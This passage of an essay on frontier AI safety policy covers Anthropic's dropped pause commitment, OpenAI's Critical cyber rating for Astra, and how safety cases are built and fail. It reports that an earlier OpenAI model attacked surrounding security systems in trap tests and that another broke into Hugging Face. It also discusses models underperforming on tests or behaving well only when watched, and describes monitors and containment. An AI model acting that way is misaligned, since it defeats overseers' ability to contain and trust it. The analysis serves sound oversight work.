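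### The dispute over the dropped pause

Many people had understood Anthropic's original policy as a promise to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In a follow-up, Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on these promises for important decisions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter argues that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

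Karnofsky replies that such policies were always meant to have escape clauses, that the plan was for them to lead to regulation, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He also asks for specifics about who promised what to whom, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

The policy's wording supports the critics, at least for the first year. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which allowed weaker safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in early 2024 because of the promise to pause had good reason to take it seriously. By 2025 the text gave less reason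 to do so, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed interim measures when the ASL-3 safeguards could not be ready at once.

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because it would have hurt Anthropic's business, and they doubt that a risk report admitting to high risk would get the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return. They point out that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

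Still, they ended up more positive than they began. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, the company could honor the promise and fall behind, leave it in place and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly, and they prefer the last. They also value the information about models used only inside the company, since a model can be dangerous before its release. They still worry most that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

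I find their ranking of the options reasonable, but it does not repair the loss of trust. 

### A threshold met in advance

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) compares this with the version from eight days earlier, in which the company wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

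A model could meet this threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other route, which Anthropic used, is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two ordinary years would. Progress multiplies from year to year, which makes a doubling larger than it sounds. In the policy's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

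ordinary year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

doubled pace: 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year

The company has to compare the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must be likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. Since July, faster research has not been enough if other factors keep overall progress level.

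Anthropic can count either an observed or an expected doubling. It based its decision on expected progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The assessment and the decision are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the decision concerned the direction of the company's research.

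Allowing forecasts makes sense because test results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is over, so a company that waits for them will act late. Anthropic has admitted that it failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a test result. Zinner and Beacon Bot note that the filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Whether earlier models had already crossed the threshold is also disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had done so. Applying the threshold requires judgement on almost everything except the number it contains, two.

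The episode offers some support for Karnofsky's argument about motives. This threshold grew out of AI R&D-5, which would have called for a pause under the old policy. Less than nine months after dropping the pause, Anthropic declared the threshold met. But a company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about important risks, so securities law may explain this candour more than the new policy does.

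The critics can also point to Anthropic's response. Meeting the threshold commits the company to the plans in the last row of the table, and it was still "evaluating the implications". It reported the finding, which once would have stopped its work, in a paragraph of a financial document. Zinner and Beacon Bot found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

### OpenAI's Critical level

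OpenAI kept the High and Critical levels of its Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

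OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. Anthropic had been in the same position on biology in 2025, but OpenAI resolved its uncertainty in less than four weeks. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on the new test than the previous model, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI placed it at Critical on 1 September.

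The evidence was clearer than in biology mainly because a tester can run an exploit on a computer and find out the same day whether it works. Someone still had to decide that success against a browser and an operating system meant success against "many" critical systems. But capability levels probably work best for abilities that a model can demonstrate in full without hurting anyone, which excludes making a biological weapon.

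The safeguards had to work against malicious users and against the model acting on its own. OpenAI took these steps:

- It isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded monitoring of them.
- It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On a set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the previous model.
- It restricted accounts that it considered high-risk more tightly.
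- It added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.
- It limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first.

OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it could not solve its assigned task. The previous model, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

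These safeguards took time, but the Critical level was not the only reason for the delay. The training pause also followed another OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back a large run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the extra work on safeguards, so we cannot tell from the dates alone how much delay the level caused. The safeguards might also interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

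According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after it announced the designation. OpenAI could declare its highest level when Anthropic had dreaded declaring its own, partly because OpenAI itself decides which safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic's staff thought their higher levels required protection that nobody could build in time. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the jailbreak attempts before any other layer of safeguards could stop them, so OpenAI had to judge that the layers together were enough. A company that wants to release a model has as strong a motive to be lenient in that judgment as it has to find that the model never crossed the threshold.

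OpenAI's levels may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

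## How a safety case is built

OpenAI released Astra after judging that several imperfect safeguards were enough when combined. A safety case sets out a judgement like this step by step, so that a reviewer can look for any step that fails. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The regulator set the safety goals, and the operators, who knew their plants best, had to show how they met those goals.

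A safety case consists of a scope, one or more objectives, arguments and evidence. Buhl and colleagues explain how a developer could write each part for a frontier model.

### Scope and objectives

The scope defines the system and the conditions under which the case holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a chatbot with a trillion parameters, trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and open to anyone with a free online account. An AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. Because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, the sketch includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompts and from "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages. The margin also covers gains from some further training. If the chatbot improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

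Nobody can examine everything that millions of people might do with a chatbot for the general public. The developer could instead write the safety case for a single application, such as checking invoices, which would be easier to defend but would only support selling the model for that use. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a developer that lets people download its model cannot take it offline if the case turns out to be wrong, so it has to foresee more before release.

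The objective defines "safe enough". Other industries often use two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and a risk below the lower one needs no further work. In between, the operator must make every reduction that is reasonably practicable. An objective can also be a comparison, such as requiring that a self-driving car cause no more harm than a human driver would. Regulators usually set the objective when the law requires a safety case. If the developer sets it, the reviewer has to assess that choice too, because a lenient objective makes the rest of the case easier to make.

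### Arguments and evidence

The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims until each one is specific enough to support with evidence. A reviewer has to check whether the smaller claims, if true, would together show that the objective is met, and whether the evidence supports each one. The evidence can include test results, mathematical models, formal proofs, expert judgements and records such as a plan for responding to incidents. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers repeat some of the tests.

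Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. One common system, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), came out of the University of York in the 1990s. It has six building blocks: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and a solution is a piece of evidence. One kind of arrow links a claim to its support, and another links it to its context. A small invented argument about the chatbot might look like this in words:

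- Top goal: in any year, the probability that someone uses the chatbot to cause an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 10<sup>-7</sup>, or one in ten million.
  - Context: anyone can open a free account, but nobody can download the model.
  - Justification: the regulator chose this limit.
  - Assumption: a biological weapon is the only way to cause so many deaths with the chatbot.
  - Strategy: follow an attack from the first attempt to the deaths, and limit the chance of each step.
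    - Few people seriously try in a year. Evidence: police records of past plots.
    - Few of them get past the safeguards. Evidence: attacks on the safeguards by hired experts.
    - Few of those can then make a working weapon that they could not have made without the chatbot. Evidence: laboratory trials with novices.
    - Few such weapons would kill 1,000 people. Evidence: past attacks and expert estimates.

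The assumption is the weakest line, because a capable chatbot might also help with a cyberattack on a hospital network or a power grid. The assumption might have gone unstated without the diagram, but because it is written down, a reviewer can spot the problem and ask for another branch of the argument.

Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers start the safety case when they plan a training run and keep it up to date after release. If the case depends on the chatbot refusing 99% of harmful requests, for example, the developer should keep measuring the refusal rate and reopen the case when someone publishes a new jailbreak.

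### A worked example with numbers

The top goal uses the illustrative limit from Buhl and colleagues. The developer can estimate the yearly probability by multiplying its estimates for the four steps of the attack. All the estimates below are invented.

| Step | First estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try in a year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that a person gets past the safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 18 in 100 |
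| Chance that this person then makes a working weapon because of the chatbot | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the weapon kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly probability | 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |

With the first estimates, the risk is half the limit and the chatbot passes. But suppose the figure for the safeguards came from a test in which one jailbreak attempt in 1,000 succeeded. A determined person does not stop after one attempt. If each attempt has the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts is

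1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.18

The risk is now about 90 times the limit, although the test result has not changed and the other three estimates are as good as before. The developer confused the chance per attempt with the chance per person. It could get back under the limit by blocking accounts after a few suspicious requests, which would reduce the number of attempts.

An estimate can also be too uncertain to show whether the risk is acceptable. If the chance of making a weapon could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the risk in the first column is between 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, so the chatbot might be five times over the limit or 200 times under it. The steps may also depend on each other, because someone clever enough to get past the safeguards is probably better than average at laboratory work. Finally, the limit applies to the total risk from all causes.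 If cyberattacks and accidents caused by the model itself each added 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, the total would be 1.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, which is over the limit even though each part is under it.

A developer might prefer to skip these estimates and point to a clean record, but no record could be long enough. Suppose catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of λ per system-year, where a system-year is one system in use for one year. The probability of seeing none in T system-years is

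P(no events) = e<sup>−λT</sup>

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

To lower this bound to 10<sup>-7</sup> a year, the developer would need T ≈ 30 million system-years without a catastrophe. Ten years without one for a single chatbot only gives a bound of 0.3 a year, which is compatible with a catastrophe every three or four years. Counting each user's copy of the chatbot as a separate system would not help, because the limit applies to all of the chatbot's use together and the copies share the same flaws.

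Splitting the risk into steps makes some of those steps testable. For example, if about 3,000 jailbreak attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would succeed, provided the attempts resemble those of real attackers. Nobody can test the last step, the chance of mass deaths, in this way.

Goemans and colleagues therefore avoid a numerical objective in their own safety case. They argue that linking test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a precision the science does not yet have, and they accept that a verbal objective leaves a lot of room for interpretation. I think they are right about the total, but the multiplication still helps find the step that matters most, as the mistake about repeated attempts shows.

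### Why the simplest argument stops working

A developer can argue that a model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards prevent it, or that the model would not do it even if it could. Safety researchers call these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments.

An inability argument is the simplest, because it does not depend on any safeguard. The developer identifies the abilities someone would need to cause a catastrophe, tests the model for them and reports that it falls short. Buhl and colleagues think companies already make this argument implicitly in the documents they publish with new models, and also expected the argument to be temporary. As models improve, they score higher on the tests, and eventually the claim that they are too weak becomes false or impossible to defend. Anthropic reached this point with biological weapons in 2025, and OpenAI reached it with cyberattacks in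 August 2026.

Improvements after release can undermine the argument too, since a model that failed a test in January may pass it in June with better tools. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, in which case a low score would be very weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

Once a model has the ability to cause harm, the developer can make a control argument, which claims that safeguards will prevent that harm. The evidence comes from testing attacks on the filters, monitoring and isolation around the model. Combining safeguards helps, but often less than it seems. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if the same tricks fool both. A control argument also has to cover a model that works against its own safeguards, which is harder to test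 than a user with a clever prompt.

To make a trustworthiness argument, the developer has to show that the model will behave well in untested situations. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, since a model that behaves well only when watched would get the same results. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to need evidence about what happens inside the model or how training shaped it. In 2024 they judged that developers did not understand their models well enough to provide this.

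Developers could also have other AI systems check the model, which Buhl and colleagues call a deference argument, but this requires a case for trusting the checkers. Or they could compare a new model with one already in use and argue that the new one adds little risk. This works for a single release, but ten small increases can add up to a large one.

Most real safety cases will probably mix these arguments. In the worked example, the claim about getting past the safeguards is a control argument, and the claim about making a weapon is partly an inability argument. A developer that strengthens one argument needs less confidence in the other, as long as the two would not fail for the same reason.

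### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), published a detailed template for an inability argument, which a developer could use to argue that a model is too weak to add an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They focused on cyberattacks partly because researchers already understood fairly well how attackers work.

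The template uses a simpler notation than GSN, called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. It relies mainly on two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into its parts, and the developer then has to show that no part is missing. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with a similar one that somebody can, and the developer then has to show that the two are similar enough. One line of the argument runs roughly like this:

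1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It does not enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. It does not enable a non-expert to match an apprentice on practice tasks that require the same skills.
4. In tests on those tasks, it did not score higher than the apprentice baseline.

To get from the first claim to the second, the developer needs "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues tell developers to look for the ones that need the least skill, because an AI model that cannot help with an easy attack probably cannot help with a difficult one. That inference is reasonable for people, but AI abilities are uneven. A model that fails at a simple task can be surprisingly good at a harder one, so a careful developer would also test a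 few difficult attacks.

The practice tasks are mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer must explain why success in these exercises predicts success in attacking a real power station or water supply. To support this explanation, the developer could ask experts for their opinion or test how people of known skill perform on the same tasks.

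The tests can run automatically, with or without a person supervising, or they can compare people who use the model with people who do not. The developer also has to show that the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's full abilities, because a low score might otherwise reflect poor prompts. Under the template, the developer writes possible objections of this kind, called "defeaters", into the case so that somebody has to answer them.

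This approach only covers known kinds of attack, because the developer cannot list the risk models for new ones in advance. For new attacks, the template asks for evidence that the developer will monitor how people use the model, revise the case when something new appears and respond quickly. This is the weakest part of the template, because it relies on the developer noticing when the model does something dangerous rather than on evidence that the model cannot do it. That argument holds only if the first new attack is small enough to survive.

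Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models had not yet led to new kinds of cyberattack. They offered the template as a way to expose the reasoning behind the tests that companies already ran, and did not expect it to guarantee safety. The template could not support the release of a model as capable as Astra, but its upper part would still be useful. OpenAI could keep the objective and the risk models, and replace the claims about weak test results with claims about its filters, monitors and limits on access.

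### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The template covers release decisions, but a model can also do damage during training if it escapes its practice environment and reaches other systems. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines therefore apply before the company starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

The documents should cover three kinds of protection, according to 卜:

- Alignment training: people and AI agents check the training data and repair practice tasks that reward cheating. Staff also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.
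- Containment: several layers of security surround the model, and testers keep trying to break through them. OpenAI stores a record of everything its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: automated monitors should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. Each high-priority alert has a deadline, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time.

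These are mainly control arguments, with some evidence for trustworthiness. None of them assumes that the model is weak.

A second staff member has to write a dissenting report, which resembles the template's defeaters but makes a particular person responsible for finding them. The reviewers with a veto include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders of a training run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check its claims. If staff discover something that could invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should immediately start a plan to pause every affected run.

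The guidelines also say that after a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by changing parts of the training or by running the model again from the same point. OpenAI should then publish its conclusions and tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible. Findings like these could improve later safety cases, because an incident shows which claim was wrong.

OpenAI still only aspires to full safety cases and is working on a framework to codify the practices. Part of the difficulty is that the model changes during the run, so an argument that was sound in the first week may not cover the model that exists in the sixth. A nuclear operator can at least expect its reactor to stay the same kind of machine. The objective also needs work, because the description of the safeguards and reviewers is detailed but mentions no level of acceptable risk. Without one, each leader with a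 veto has to decide what "safe enough" means, and two leaders could read the same evidence and disagree without either being mistaken.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model during research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. During research, OpenAI focuses on containing the model. Before and during use by staff, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, the safeguards also have to deal with misuse by very large numbers of people. A separate safety case for each stage would make sense because the scope changes. For example, evidence that a model cannot escape from an isolated computer does little to show what will happen when thousands of employees connect it to their files.

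Some of the November measures are easy to check. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which an auditor could test by giving the order and timing the result. An auditor would find it much harder to check how often the monitors miss something, and a fast stop is useful only after somebody or something has noticed the problem.

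### Ordinary harms and the BIG argument

Habli and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI deal almost entirely with large-scale risks. They consider this work essential, but they want to connect it with the harm that AI can do to individuals in everyday use. For example, a model that passes every test for weapons and cyberattacks could still invent a patient's allergy when a hospital uses it. Habli and colleagues also object that these safety cases examine the model apart from any particular setting, while safety engineers normally look at the whole system, including the people in it.

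Habli and colleagues propose an alternative called the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means that the developer weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, and discusses the trade-offs with the people affected. "Integrated" means that technical claims connect to claims about the setting. Their example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors know that a drug that raises blood pressure would harm a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers can penalise the model for such advice in training, and the safety case should show how the penalty follows from the doctors' knowledge. "Grounded" means that measures such as accuracy count only if they relate to a specific hazard. A model that is right for 99% of patients may be unsafe if the other 1% are the sickest.

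The BIG argument has four parts. The table applies them to an invented hospital system that combines a sepsis model with a general-purpose chatbot.

| Part | What the hospital would have to argue |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Patients and staff can accept the trade-offs, for instance between faster treatment and the use of private records |
| The whole system | Doctors have time to question a recommendation, and treatment can continue if the software fails |
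| The model built for one purpose | The sepsis model learned from records that represent the hospital's own patients |
| The general-purpose model | The chatbot rarely invents facts when it summarises a patient's notes, and its safeguards against misuse work |

Catastrophic risks mostly belong in the last part, but Habli and colleagues argue that even these depend on the setting. The claim that a model could enable a non-expert to develop a biological weapon assumes that a hostile person exists who can get the necessary materials. In the worked example, the number of people who try and the deaths a weapon would cause are also mostly facts about the world. A developer can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model, and the risk can also rise when the model hasn't changed.

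The broader design seems better for hospitals, cars and other settings where people already know many of the hazards, but it is less clear who could write the whole case. A hospital knows its patients but usually doesn't know how the developer trained the chatbot, and the developer cannot anticipate the conditions in every hospital. The developer would probably argue once that the general-purpose model is safe, and each customer would add the other parts of the case. Whenever the developer updated the model, every customer would have to check whether its own case still held.

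## How safety cases are reviewed and how they fail

A safety case is a developer's argument in its own favour, so somebody else has to check it for mistakes. Oil and gas platforms in British waters are a good example of this review, because the law sets out the steps and the industry has followed them for more than thirty years.

### From submission to the next version

The company that runs a platform writes the safety case, consults the workers' safety representatives about it, and sends it to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It must send the case for a new production platform at least six months before the platform starts up. Specialists in fires, structures, wells and other subjects then read the parts they know about and send back questions. They might ask why the company thinks a wall would survive an explosion, or how it knows that people could reach the lifeboats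 through smoke. The company answers, and often has to revise the case.

HSE then accepts the case or refuses it, and the platform cannot legally operate without acceptance. HSE can refuse because the company left out a major hazard, made a claim that its evidence does not support, or failed to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Acceptance means only that the case meets the regulations, and the company stays responsible for the platform's safety.

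No one can tell from a document whether the fire pumps work, so the company must have independent specialists check the equipment that safety depends on. HSE inspectors also visit the platform to compare it with its safety case. A company that ignores the safety procedures in its safety case breaks the law.

Before making a material change, such as connecting a new gas pipeline, the company must revise the case and get HSE to accept the new version. It must also review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years, or sooner if HSE demands it.

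A frontier model's safety case would need new versions much more often than a platform's does. The larger difference is that everyone who can veto a training run at OpenAI works for the company.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

The offshore rules came out of the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, on 6 July 1988. That day, a maintenance crew removed a safety valve from a pump and closed the open pipe with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift did not know the valve was missing. When a second pump failed, they started the first one, and the escaping gas exploded.

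Piper Alpha's walls could hold back a fire but not an explosion. The crew had switched the firefighting pumps to manual control to protect divers, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards the fire, and after about 20 minutes the first of the large gas pipelines burst. The disaster killed 167 people, many of them from smoke in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for helicopters that could not land.

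Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published 106 recommendations in November 1990. He found that Occidental's staff often did not follow its written procedure for handing over unfinished maintenance. A report written for the company had warned that a long fire fed by the gas pipelines could destroy the platform, but managers had thought this too unlikely to act on. Government inspectors had visited weeks before the fire, but Cullen thought their inspections were too superficial to test whether the platform was safe.

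Cullen wanted every operator to analyse its own platform systematically, including how people would shelter from a fire and escape, and to submit the result as a safety case. He thought the main purpose was for the company to satisfy itself that its operations were safe, and that convincing the regulator was secondary. He also recommended replacing many detailed rules with goals, and taking responsibility for offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. The government accepted all of this, and the safety case regulations followed in 1992.

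### Whether the regime prevented accidents

Britain has had no platform disaster on that scale since, and operators have reported fewer serious oil and gas leaks. This is weak evidence for safety cases, because other changes could also explain the improvement. A 1989 law had already required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines. The industry got a new regulator at about the same time as safety cases were introduced, and from 2000 HSE ran a campaign to reduce leaks. The safety case regulations also applied to every platform in British waters, so there were no similar platforms without safety cases to compare them with.

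Disasters are also too rare for a clean record to prove much. Britain had one on the scale of Piper Alpha between the first North Sea gas in 1967 and 1988, or one in 21 years. If the regulations had changed nothing and the rate had stayed the same, the probability of no such disaster in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would be

e<sup>−33/21</sup> ≈ 0.21

So even a useless regime would have had about a one in five chance of this record. The real calculation is harder, because the number of platforms and workers has changed and nobody can estimate a rate well from a single event.

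HSE's own inspections suggest that accepting a safety case does not ensure that the operator maintains the equipment it describes. Between 2004 and 2007, inspectors examined about a hundred offshore installations with accepted safety cases and found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. The cases described equipment that worked, but in many places the operators had let it deteriorate.

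### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 men on board died. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment beside a tank and touched a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines. Engineers had created this danger in stages. The original design, which entered service in 1969, put part of the hot-air system close to the fuel. A modification around 1979 added more hot pipework, and air-to-air refuelling, first fitted hurriedly for the Falklands War in 1982, created a new way for fuel to escape.

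BAE Systems, which had inherited the design from the original manufacturer, prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet. The engineers inspected the aircraft zone by zone to find places where a fault in one system could set off a fault in another, which was a sensible way to look for this kind of fire. They recorded a possible fire in the relevant compartment but never assessed it properly, and the safety case treated it as improbable.

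The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of the Nimrod for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and believed that a careful one would have prevented the loss. Most of the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. When people have already decided that an aircraft is safe, they don't expect to learn anything from preparing a safety case, and the work becomes a matter of filling in forms.

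That record was much weaker evidence than they thought. It covered many years in which the aircraft had less hot pipework or refuelled in the air less often, and it provided little evidence of how ageing seals would behave. A frontier developer could make the same mistake if it gave its model new tools and then cited a year of safe use from before the change.

Outsourcing made the assumption harder to correct. The ministry's team left the analysis to BAE Systems and put a fairly junior person in charge of managing it. The crews and mechanics, who knew where the aircraft leaked, had little part in it. BAE Systems handed over the work in 2004 with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company nevertheless gave its customer the impression that the job was done. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards in a way he considered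 plainly inadequate.

The ministry also had an independent reviewer, the defence technology company QinetiQ, which was supposed to advise it on whether the work was good enough. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ supported the safety case without having read BAE Systems' reports. With three organisations involved, each could assume that another had thought the risks through.

This was hard to see from the paperwork. The safety case ran to many volumes, and a reader who saw its lists of hazards would reasonably have believed that someone had worked through them. Then in November 2004 a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod. This gave the ministry a new reason to return to the safety case and examine what such a pipe could do near fuel, but it did not do so.

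Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, written mainly by the people who operate the equipment, and easy for those people to use. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The ministry considered the new name but rejected it.

### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that setting out to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. People will look for evidence that the system is safe and interpret doubtful evidence as support for that conclusion. Engineers trying to show that the same system is unsafe would run different tests and notice different things. Leveson would start with the ways the system could cause an accident and work backwards to their causes.

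Two honest teams could test the filters on the chatbot in the earlier examples differently, depending on what they wanted to show. A team trying to show that the filters work might collect 3,000 failed jailbreak attempts, while a team trying to show that they don't would offer a large reward for a successful one and keep changing its methods until the money ran out.

Leveson has praised the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme as an alternative. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Inspectors require measurements, test results and other checkable facts for every part that keeps water out or helps the submarine surface, and do not accept a persuasive argument instead. The Navy has lost no submarine certified under the programme, but as with the offshore record, other changes over the same period may explain part of this. SUBSAFE also covers a narrow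 danger that engineers understand well, while developers have no equivalent list of parts to check when a language model might deceive them.

Defenders of safety cases have three main replies. One is independent challenge, in which someone with no stake in approval looks for flaws in the argument. This helps only if the challenger has time, information and a reason to press objections. QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE Systems, but its involvement did not prevent the Nimrod crash that killed the crew.

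Another reply is to record doubts in the safety case itself. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed a version called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows only as the writers list reasons it might be false and rule them out. The "defeaters" in the cyberattack template work similarly. A writer can still list only the doubts that are easy to answer, so this works best when someone else writes the list.

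The third is to require a search for evidence against the claim. The 2007 edition of the British defence standard on safety, published a year after the Nimrod crash, told contractors to keep trying to refute their own arguments and called anything they found "counter-evidence". Under such a rule, the ministry would have had to explain how the burst pipe of 2004 affected the Nimrod's safety case.

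These replies reduce the bias but don't remove it. Confirmation bias also affects fixed tests, because a developer wants to pass and can choose a setup that produces a pass. A written argument at least gives a critic more to challenge. But Leveson's point is a good reason to pay the critic separately and to judge the critic by the faults they find.

### How little anyone has measured

Leveson also looked for evidence that safety cases work and found mostly personal opinions and advice on how to write them. In a 2003 literature review for HSE, the consultancy Vectra found mainly perceived benefits and drawbacks of British safety case regimes. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases for AI, concede that there is little empirical evidence. They point out that practitioners mostly consider the method effective, but practitioners have also invested the most in it.

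A few researchers have studied safety arguments rather than accidents. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues examined arguments that experts had written for real projects and found enough faulty reasoning to sort it into types, such as drawing a conclusion from evidence that leaves something out. Reviewers can catch such errors if they know what to look for, but the study does not establish how often they do, or whether systems with sounder arguments have fewer accidents.

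Some engineers want to calculate how much confidence a whole argument deserves. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found that supporters of the proposed methods usually offered an example with a plausible answer, and seldom a controlled experiment or a comparison with history. They then constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers. If a developer reports 97% confidence in its safety case, that figure may therefore be a poor measure of how much confidence the case deserves.

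Researchers could run better studies by planting errors in a set of safety cases and counting how many each kind of reviewer finds, or by having one group of engineers write a safety case while another looks for hazards in the same system. They would learn little about whether safety cases prevent deaths, but they could test Leveson's objection directly without waiting for accidents.

### Whether AI researchers have borrowed the right method

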